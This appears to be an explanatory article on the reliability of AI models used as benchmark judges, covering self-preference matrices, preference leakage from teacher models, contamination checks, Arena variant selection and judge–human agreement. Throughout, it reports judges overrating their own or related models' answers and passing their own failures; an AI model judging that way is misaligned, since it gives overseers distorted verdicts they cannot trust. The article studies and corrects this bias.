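If a judge gives a model 75 when the reference is 70, and is 2 points too generous on average, the deviation is +3. Here is part of the resulting matrix, with judges in rows and the models they scored in columns.

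| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | **+10.9** | +1.6 | +0.5 | −12.5 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +3.2 | **+2.6** | +1.7 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +0.4 | **−0.2** | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −2.1 | +0.7 | +2.5 | **+4.6** | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.9 | **+1.5** |

The bold figures on the diagonal are the scores judges gave themselves. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. A positive figure on the diagonal is not enough to show self-preference, because its meaning also depends on the rest of its row and column. Llama 4 Scout overrated itself by 2.6 points, but several unrelated judges overrated it by more, including Gemma 3 27B (4.4) and Qwen 3 4B (6.9). The self-preference ratios on HealthBench support this reading. They were 0.80 for Scout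 and 0.71 for Maverick, so neither Llama model favoured itself.

The column also qualifies the result for Gemma 3 4B. Most of the weaker judges overrated it and underrated GPT-5, as one would expect of judges that miss differences in quality and so give all models more similar scores. Gemma still overrated itself by much more than they overrated it, but some of the 10.9 points probably reflects poor judging.

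The difference between two cells in the same row shows how much a judge affects a lead. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 2.6 points larger than in the reference (4.6 − 2.0). With Claude as the judge, it is 0.4 points larger (1.9 − 1.5). Changing the judge moves the lead by a little over 2 points. That is too little to change the order of these two models, because GPT-5's reference score was 17 points higher than Claude's, but it could easily decide a close contest.

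A matrix can also show whether judges favour other models from their own family, which appears as a block of positive figures around the diagonal. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that mark answers about images, found that nine of the 12 scores Qwen models gave one another were too high. All the judges in that study favoured themselves to some degree.

### The most exposed criteria

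Pombal and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a HealthBench criterion increased the odds that a judge would overrate its own answer in particular.

| Feature | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Theme: communication | × 6.5 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | × 2.2 |
| Theme: global health | × 2.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | × 1.5 |
| Negative criterion | × 1.08 |

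On negative criteria, which deduct points for faults, judges were slightly more likely to overlook a fault in their own answers. The effect of the communication theme is large but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 38. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it measures, and criteria labelled "communication quality" showed no extra self-preference. The theme result therefore applies to conversations that test communication, not to every criterion about tone or clarity.

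### Is the preference earned?

Strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. Models that did better on a task judged it more accurately and chose their own answers more often. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

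When the same model's solution was incorrect and the other model's was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom the only one to make a mistake. Suppose a model chooses its own solution in 196 of the 200 comparisons where only it is right, and in seven of the eight where only the other model is right. Then 196 of its 203 votes for itself are correct, although it recognised only one of its eight mistakes.

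Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such a test lacks a control. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured

excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer.

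On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of being better than the correct alternative, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, a difference of 19.3 points. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than other models' (32.9% against 37.6%). Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

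Roytburg and colleagues' findings are the strongest evidence that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference. They don't account for the results on LiveCodeBench, because Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares a judge's own failures with those of other models, and their stricter check uses the same tests for both. Roytburg and colleagues also found that the excess self-preference tended to remain in larger models, and most of the judges they tested were older or smaller than GPT-5. Their control matches answers only by outcome, so one wrong answer may still be more persuasive than another.

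### Estimates for open-ended answers

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models acted as judges. In simplified notation, their regression is

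judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (own answer) + d × (relative's answer).

Each term in brackets is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. The coefficient a measures how lenient the judge is, b how closely it follows the human ratings, c how much it favours its own answers, and d how much it favours answers from its model family. With a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.25, a judge would give its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40 when people rated both at 0.5.

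GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the bias.

This method assumes that people and judges have the same style preferences. If a judge favours bold headings more than people do, and uses them more than its rivals do, the regression will count its preference for headings as self-preference. Controlling for length made almost no difference to Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates, but they didn't control for formatting.

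Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided human ratings by using pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated almost equally. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair.

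| Judge | Chose itself | Chose designated answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Greater capability did not reduce the bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of the 20 at telling good answers from bad ones, yet it favoured itself the most. DeepSeek-V3-0324 also wrote very good answers and was almost neutral.

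The subtraction used by Yang and colleagues doesn't seem able to remove general preferences for style, though they argue that it does. Which of the two answers counts as "designated" is arbitrary, so bullet points will appear in the designated answer about as often as in the other one. If a judge favours bullet points and its own answers are full of them, that preference will still look like self-preference. The quality ratings are another weakness, because any bias in GPT-5 Chat or Gemini 2.5 Pro affects which answers count as equal.

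Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference varied by task. It favoured itself on code, showed no significant self-preference by the ratio on IFEval or HealthBench, and preferred other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' test. A benchmark team therefore can't assume that a model's self-preference measured elsewhere will hold for the team's own questions.

### What a panel can and can't remove

The most common remedy is a panel of judges from different developers. If a panel of five averages its scores and one judge overrates itself by 5 points, the panel overrates that model by 1 point. Pombal and colleagues tested panels that decide each criterion by majority vote. The table compares each member's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same member's programs.

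| Member | Judging alone | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel reduced the ratio significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, it lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.19, but neither change was statistically significant.

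The panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 can't have caused this alone, because it had one vote and a majority needs three. At least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time, probably because GPT-5's errors are hard to see. If so, ratios well below 1 for Llama and Gemma would mean that their errors are easy to see.

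Majority voting works well only when judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of failed criteria. If their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly pass a failed criterion only 5.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will do so 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. Similarly, if all five judges overrate a model by 5 points because they favour its style, their average score will also be 5 points too high.

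To measure shared mistakes, Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed. The correct verdict was always "not met", so agreement beyond chance had to come from judges being wrong about the same answers. The five judges' errors overlapped only partly, with agreement of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The IFEval figure is based on only 60 verdicts per judge.

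Judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. They may share a preference because they learned from similar text, or because one developer trained its model on another's output. Desai and colleagues found that detectors mistook nearly all of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, which is a reason to ask how much a Kimi judge adds to a panel that already includes Claude.

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could better resist misleading cues when one model reviewed another's reasoning. This evidence is related to self-preference, though they did not test it directly. When a prompt claimed that experts endorsed a certain option, Qwen2.5-72B gave the correct answer 66.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when it reviewed a smaller Qwen model's reasoning, and to 82.8% when GPT-4o reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. These two gains aren't directly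 comparable because the first model differed between the chains. When the user stated a preference for one option, GPT-4o's review did not help (64.0% against 65.5%), while GLM-5's raised accuracy to 89.0%. The reviewer must not share the weakness it is meant to correct, and choosing one from another model family doesn't ensure that.

Choosing accurate judges may not ensure that a panel is less biased. Pombal and colleagues attribute lower panel bias to the accuracy of the members, but their regression can't support this because it doesn't measure how the panels voted. It predicts the members' average self-preference when each judges alone, and this average rises with accuracy.

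### Other corrections

A benchmark team can go further and exclude models from the same family from the panel that scores each model. Pombal and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated HealthBench's reference verdicts without votes from the judge's own family. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. GPT-oss-120B had looked perfectly fair partly because its own votes had helped to determine the reference verdicts.

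Exclusion can skew the comparison if judges differ in strictness. Suppose judges A, B and C have no favourites, but A gives everyone 6 points less than the others do. Model B, scored by A and C, loses 3 points on average, while model A gains a 3-point lead because it is scored only by B and C. The team can prevent this by first subtracting each judge's average deviation, as in the HealthBench matrix.

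Dropping criteria on which judges disagree also lowered the average ratio on IFEval. However, disputed criteria may be the ones that best separate strong models, and removing them changes what the benchmark measures. The method also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because they agree on the criteria it affects.

Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong bias. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average.

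Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with their control in place, and some Qwen models became more biased. On IFEval, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes favoured itself, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63.

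A team with human ratings can correct the scores afterwards. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the judge's estimated bias towards its own answers and those of other models in its family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more general method based on calibration. A judge is calibrated if, when it gives an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. It can be calibrated overall but not within a group, such as pairs in which only one answer comes from its own family. If people prefer the family's answer in only 65% of the pairs where the judge gives it an 80% chance, the judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

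CallM learns such errors from comparisons that people have already judged, then adjusts the judge's confidence across many overlapping groups at once, without changing the judge itself. Developers can name a group they are worried about, such as the judge's own model family, or use the method to find patterns in a numerical representation of the text. The paper proves that naming a group gives a tighter limit on the remaining bias. In tests on five benchmarks, CallM reduced calibration errors for both named and unnamed groups and predicted human preferences better than the original judge.

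CallM calibrates judges against human ratings, so it can correct a preference that every judge on a panel shares, unless the human raters share it too. If the raters liked long answers with confident wording, the calibrated judge will continue to reward such answers.

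## Checks for contamination and for tuning to the leaderboard

An unbiased judge can still produce a misleading ranking if the way a model was trained or selected inflated its score. The model may have been trained on the test questions, or on text that the judge or a related model wrote. Its developer may also have tried many variants on the leaderboard and kept the one with the highest score. A check that detects one of these causes usually misses the others.

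### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on nearly all the text they can get, which can easily include public test questions. Leaving out known benchmarks only partly solves this, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), because other people copy the questions into new datasets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found the problem even in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

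A model can also benefit from having seen questions in training that it can't recite, so testers look for indirect signs. One is a gap between scores on old and new questions. Suppose model X answers 80% of the questions that predate the end of its training data and 70% of later ones, while model Y scores 76% and 72% on the same two sets. If the later questions are harder, that would affect both models, so X's extra drop of 6 points needs another explanation. X may have been contaminated, or it may know less about the topics of the later questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar test that compares benchmarks and looks for unusual rises in scores after a benchmark's release.

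Researchers can also write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated its questions automatically, then hid parts of multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill them in. A model that has memorised a question can supply a missing option even when the rest of the question gives no clue. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly far less often on the new questions than on older benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

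New questions protect against contamination only while they are private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes its leaderboard and a few sample questions but keeps the real test questions secret, so outsiders can't check them for errors. Testing a model on a company's own servers also reveals the questions to that company.

Testers can check for contamination with less effort by paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, and seeing whether the model still gets it right. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes shifted scores drastically. A drop suggests that the model relied on familiar wording, but the model may also be sensitive to phrasing in questions it has never seen. A model trained on reworded copies of the questions may still pass.

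*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains many items that ask the same thing as a test question in different words, even though Olmo's developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. The researchers then trained models on such items. Accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test built around short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. With a realistic number of duplicates, scores also rose on held-back questions from the same benchmark.

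A model can therefore get better at one kind of test question without getting better at reasoning in general, and testing it on new questions of the same kind won't show the difference. The study recommends reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the first. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that test. Gains from training on near-copies are not always limited to one test, since improvement on MBPP, a set of programming problems, carried over to another programming test. The 22 points come from deliberate training and don't estimate how inflated any released model's score is.

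To judge whether contamination could explain a lead, it helps to calculate the most it could add:

gain = share of questions contaminated × rise in accuracy on those questions.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) used wording matches to find that 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions were contaminated. A model that would otherwise get 80% of the contaminated questions right can gain at most 0.138 × 20 = 2.8 points on the whole test. The paper's own estimates for separate subject categories range from 3.0 to 5.4 points. Contamination on that scale could change the order of two models with similar scores but not create a ten-point lead. The true share of contaminated questions may be higher, since matching wording misses paraphrases.

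### When the rubric is public

A leaked rubric helps with more questions than a leaked answer key does, because it also shows which habits earn points on other questions. For example, a developer could see how many of HealthBench's criteria reward completeness and train a model to add one more recommendation to every medical answer.

Developers can use a rubric as an automatic reward during training. In October 2026, Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported doing this with image models. It combined rubric scores with 5 million user votes, and the training raised one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard.

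To check whether a leading model was tuned to the published rubric, experts can write a second, unpublished rubric for the same questions and rescore the existing answers with it. If the model's lead shrinks much more than the differences between other models do, the lead probably depended on the published criteria. This is a better check than using new questions, which won't expose the tuning if their criteria reward the same habits.

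### Learning from the judge

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. If the teacher later judges the student's answers, it may reward habits the student learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary self-preference because the judge favours a different model, possibly from another company. Barring models from judging their own answers therefore doesn't prevent this bias.

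In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They started from base models, so that the students would not already have picked up another chat model's habits. The teachers then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. For each student, the researchers calculated

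excess = (win rate with its teacher as judge − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average covers its own teacher and the rival student's teacher. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the score is 12/50, or 24%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the leakage score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%, so leakage is common but not universal. All the large scores come from pairs that include Gemini. Because the measure averages over two judges, it can't show whether both favoured their own students or the effect came mostly from Gemini.

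Li and colleagues then varied how closely the teacher was related to the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of teacher to judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

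In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student. This extra step barely reduced the preference. The preference was much weaker when the teacher and judge were related but different models, such as GPT-4o as teacher and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and weaker still with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge. The score was only 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating its answers.

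The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their students' work. But a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the teachers had left recognisable traits. Li and colleagues tested whether judges rewarded those traits by having another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the student's style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing its formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Stylistic fit accounts for about half of the leakage in the first pair and a quarter in the second. The rest may come from traits that the rewriting missed.

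Student models can also inherit preferences that are harder to see. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students took on their teachers' value preferences after training only on the teachers' labels for other tasks. Cleaning up the layout of training answers may therefore not remove every inherited preference.

The direct check is to score the student model with a judge that did not help produce its training data. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for search systems, using one judge to label the training data and an independent one to score the results. A model that learned directly from the labels scored 0.577 out of 1, while a simpler model that learned from that model scored 0.771. The researchers suspect that the first model had picked up quirks of the labelling judge that didn't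 raise its score with the independent one. They also concede that separating the judges can't rule out shared influences from the text on which all the models were originally trained.

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so it may be unclear which judges on a public leaderboard are independent of the models they score. A benchmark team can still compare a model's lead under judges from several model families. If Claude ranks a model much higher than other judges do, and human readers agree with the other judges, the model may have been trained on Claude's output.

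Human verdicts, where they exist, can also help correct the judge. When one of the two answers being compared came from a model that had learned from GPT models, GPT-4's errors favoured that model by 17.8 percentage points. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced this bias to 7.3 points, while with a prompt meant to counter it, the bias was 18.3 points.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release in April 2025, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their objection is mathematical and doesn't depend on their motives.

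Every Arena score contains some random error. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score after n votes is about 347/√n Elo points, or 2/√n on the Bradley-Terry scale. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so if all 27 variants are equally good, the best score will exceed their true level by about two standard errors on average.

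| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected bonus, best of 5 | Expected bonus, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 |

In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The same approximation gives 14, which roughly agrees. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger effects, although their paper gives the result as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the size of this effect depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose.

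Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and at that level of precision a 17-point gap is ordinary luck. But this supports the researchers' point, because a developer who could keep the better score would gain several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is probably due to more than luck.

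Fresh votes remove the lucky part of a score but not the real differences between variants. If Arena pools old and new votes, a lucky bonus of 13 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 6 after another 3,000. Now suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant has 3,000 votes. The top scorer of 27 variants will then score about 33 points above the average variant, of which about 28 are real and 5 are luck.

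*Feedback on Figure 7* treats the real part of the gain as harmless, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. That is true if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. But if the 27 variants have the same knowledge and differ only in length, layout and tone, the lasting 28 points come entirely from stylistic fit, and the developer has used the leaderboard to find out which style voters like. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complains that Arena's first replies did not address this kind of cherry-picking.

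### Training on Arena's data

Developers who test models on the Arena also collect its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested each copy on MMLU and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

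| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses fixed questions and a model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about live votes from people. That objection was reasonable in 2025, but Arena's later success with FLUX.2-dev shows that training on Arena votes can raise a model's live rank, at least for images.

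The MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model might get better at following users' instructions without scoring higher on it. The experiment shows that the benefit didn't extend to academic knowledge, but some of that benefit could still help people who ask questions like those on the Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that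 it had customised the submitted model "to optimize for human preference".

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the submitted version fell from second to fifth with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. The two versions were 30 places apart, so most of the difference between them seems to come from something style control doesn't adjust for, such as tone, or from the quality of the answers. Ranks are too crude for a more precise estimate, because a few points can separate many models in one part of a leaderboard and hardly any in another.

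Luck in choosing among variants probably played a small part. Cohere's identical copies were 17 points and five places apart, so if the models were similarly spaced, a 22-point bonus would be worth about six places. Deliberate tuning better explains the rest, and Arena confirmed in its statement that Meta had tuned the model to please voters. The episode is good evidence that two versions of one model can differ greatly in their appeal to voters. It doesn't show that the submitted version was less capable than its rank suggested, because Meta didn't release that version for others to test.

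### What Arena now requires

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, make it publicly available within two weeks, and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested.

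The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that can set the length and tone of every answer. The current version no longer mentions this option.

The rules on selection are looser. Developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena shares the results only with them. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned that if more than ten variants were being tested at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025 for any released model it had first tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many.

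This deals with luck but not with selection for style. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit developers to, for example, three variants at a time. Willison asked for a footnote on each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tried and their scores. The current policy requires neither, so readers can't calculate the expected bonus for a particular model.

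Counting variants may soon be less informative. On July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval, a model trained on millions of votes to predict which answer users will prefer. Its rankings of new models correlate above 0.98 with those from live votes and take under an hour to produce. Arena suggests using it to shortlist promising models before a live test. A developer that screened 1,000 variants this way could expect the best to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. It might then submit only that variant to a live vote.

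## Comparing model judges with human experts

Arena tested AutoEval by comparing its rankings with those from people's votes. Benchmark teams that use a language model as judge usually check individual verdicts instead, by having people mark a sample of the same answers and counting how often the judge agrees with them. The count is easy to misread, because some agreement happens by chance and because a judge can agree with people very often while still favouring one model.

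### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a physician and a judge each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Physician: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, but a judge that marked every answer as met without reading it would agree on 80. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

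κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if both had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random. Here p_e is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.48. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0. If the physician and the judge had each passed half the answers, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

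Experts also disagree with one another, so researchers compare a judge's agreement with experts to the agreement between two experts. Suppose each expert gives the majority view 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes otherwise. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each expert 80% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other. A judge that agrees with each expert only 68% of the time goes against the majority on one answer in five. Each expert does too, but different experts' mistakes largely cancel out, while a judge may make the same kind of mistake every time.

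### Which model gains from the errors

Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 100 questions, and experts pass 60 answers from each. A judge agrees with the experts on 170 of the 200 verdicts, or 85%. The 30 errors could be distributed in very different ways.

| Judge's errors | X's score | Y's score | X's lead | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wrong passes for each model | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0.67 |
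| 30 wrong passes for X | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 15 wrong passes for X, 15 wrong fails for Y | 75 | 45 | 30 | 0.69 |

The agreement rate is the same in every row, and the highest kappa belongs to a judge that invents a 30-point lead. A better check starts from the judge's error for each model m:

e_m = share of m's answers wrongly passed − share wrongly failed.

The judge's score for a model is the experts' score plus this error, so

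judge's lead = experts' lead + (e_X − e_Y).

If the judge is equally lenient to both models, the errors cancel and the lead is right. Calculating a separate agreement rate for each model is not enough to show whether this happens. In the last row, the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of X's answers and 85% of Y's. The check also has to count how many errors raise each model's score and how many lower it. If the overall agreement rate is a, the lead can be wrong by up to 2(1 − a), which is 30 points at 85% agreement and 4 points at 98%.

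### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A team can also use these errors to correct the scores. The judge marks every answer, experts mark a random sample from each model, and the team calculates

corrected score = judge's score on all answers − judge's error on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 75% of X's 5,000 answers and 70% of Y's, and experts check 100 answers from each model. Among X's checked answers, the judge wrongly passed 15 and wrongly failed 3, so it overstated X's pass rate by 12 percentage points. Among Y's, it wrongly passed 8 and wrongly failed 4, an overstatement of 4 points. Subtracting these errors gives corrected scores of 63% for X and 66% for Y, which puts Y ahead.

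With samples this small, however, the margin of error on the corrected lead is about 10 points, so Y's 3-point lead could easily be chance. The experts' marks alone would have given a margin of about 13 points. Experts would have to mark about 400 answers from each model to bring the corrected margin down to 5 points. The sample also needs to include answers from every model in the ranking, because the judge's error on Y's answers can't be used to correct X's score.

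### Physicians and HealthBench

For testing judges on HealthBench, OpenAI published physicians' verdicts on 29,511 decisions about whether an answer meets one of the "consensus" criteria, 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. Between two and five physicians made each decision. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used these verdicts to test their own judge, Gemma-4-31B. They scored it by macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and on "not met", so a judge can't do well by passing everything. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another.

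Gemma grades as well as a physician by that measure, but its scores still differ greatly from those of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge. The table shows the scores that three judges gave gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge | Full test | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

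Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The physicians marked only the consensus criteria, so the comparison with them didn't test the verdicts on which Gemma is most lenient. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that no single constant can convert one judge's scores into the other's. The difference could also change a ranking, because Gemma's leniency gives the most help to models that fail many conversation-specific criteria.

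In their other test, AutoMOOVE, a judge picks the better of two answers to a patient case, and the results show how much the choice of sample matters. Gemma's kappa with the clinicians was 0.58 on the 576 pairs for which all the clinicians had chosen the same verdict. On all 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed, it was 0.36, still slightly higher than a single clinician's kappa of 0.31 with the majority of the others. But disputed pairs are likely when models are closely matched, which is also when the judge is most needed.

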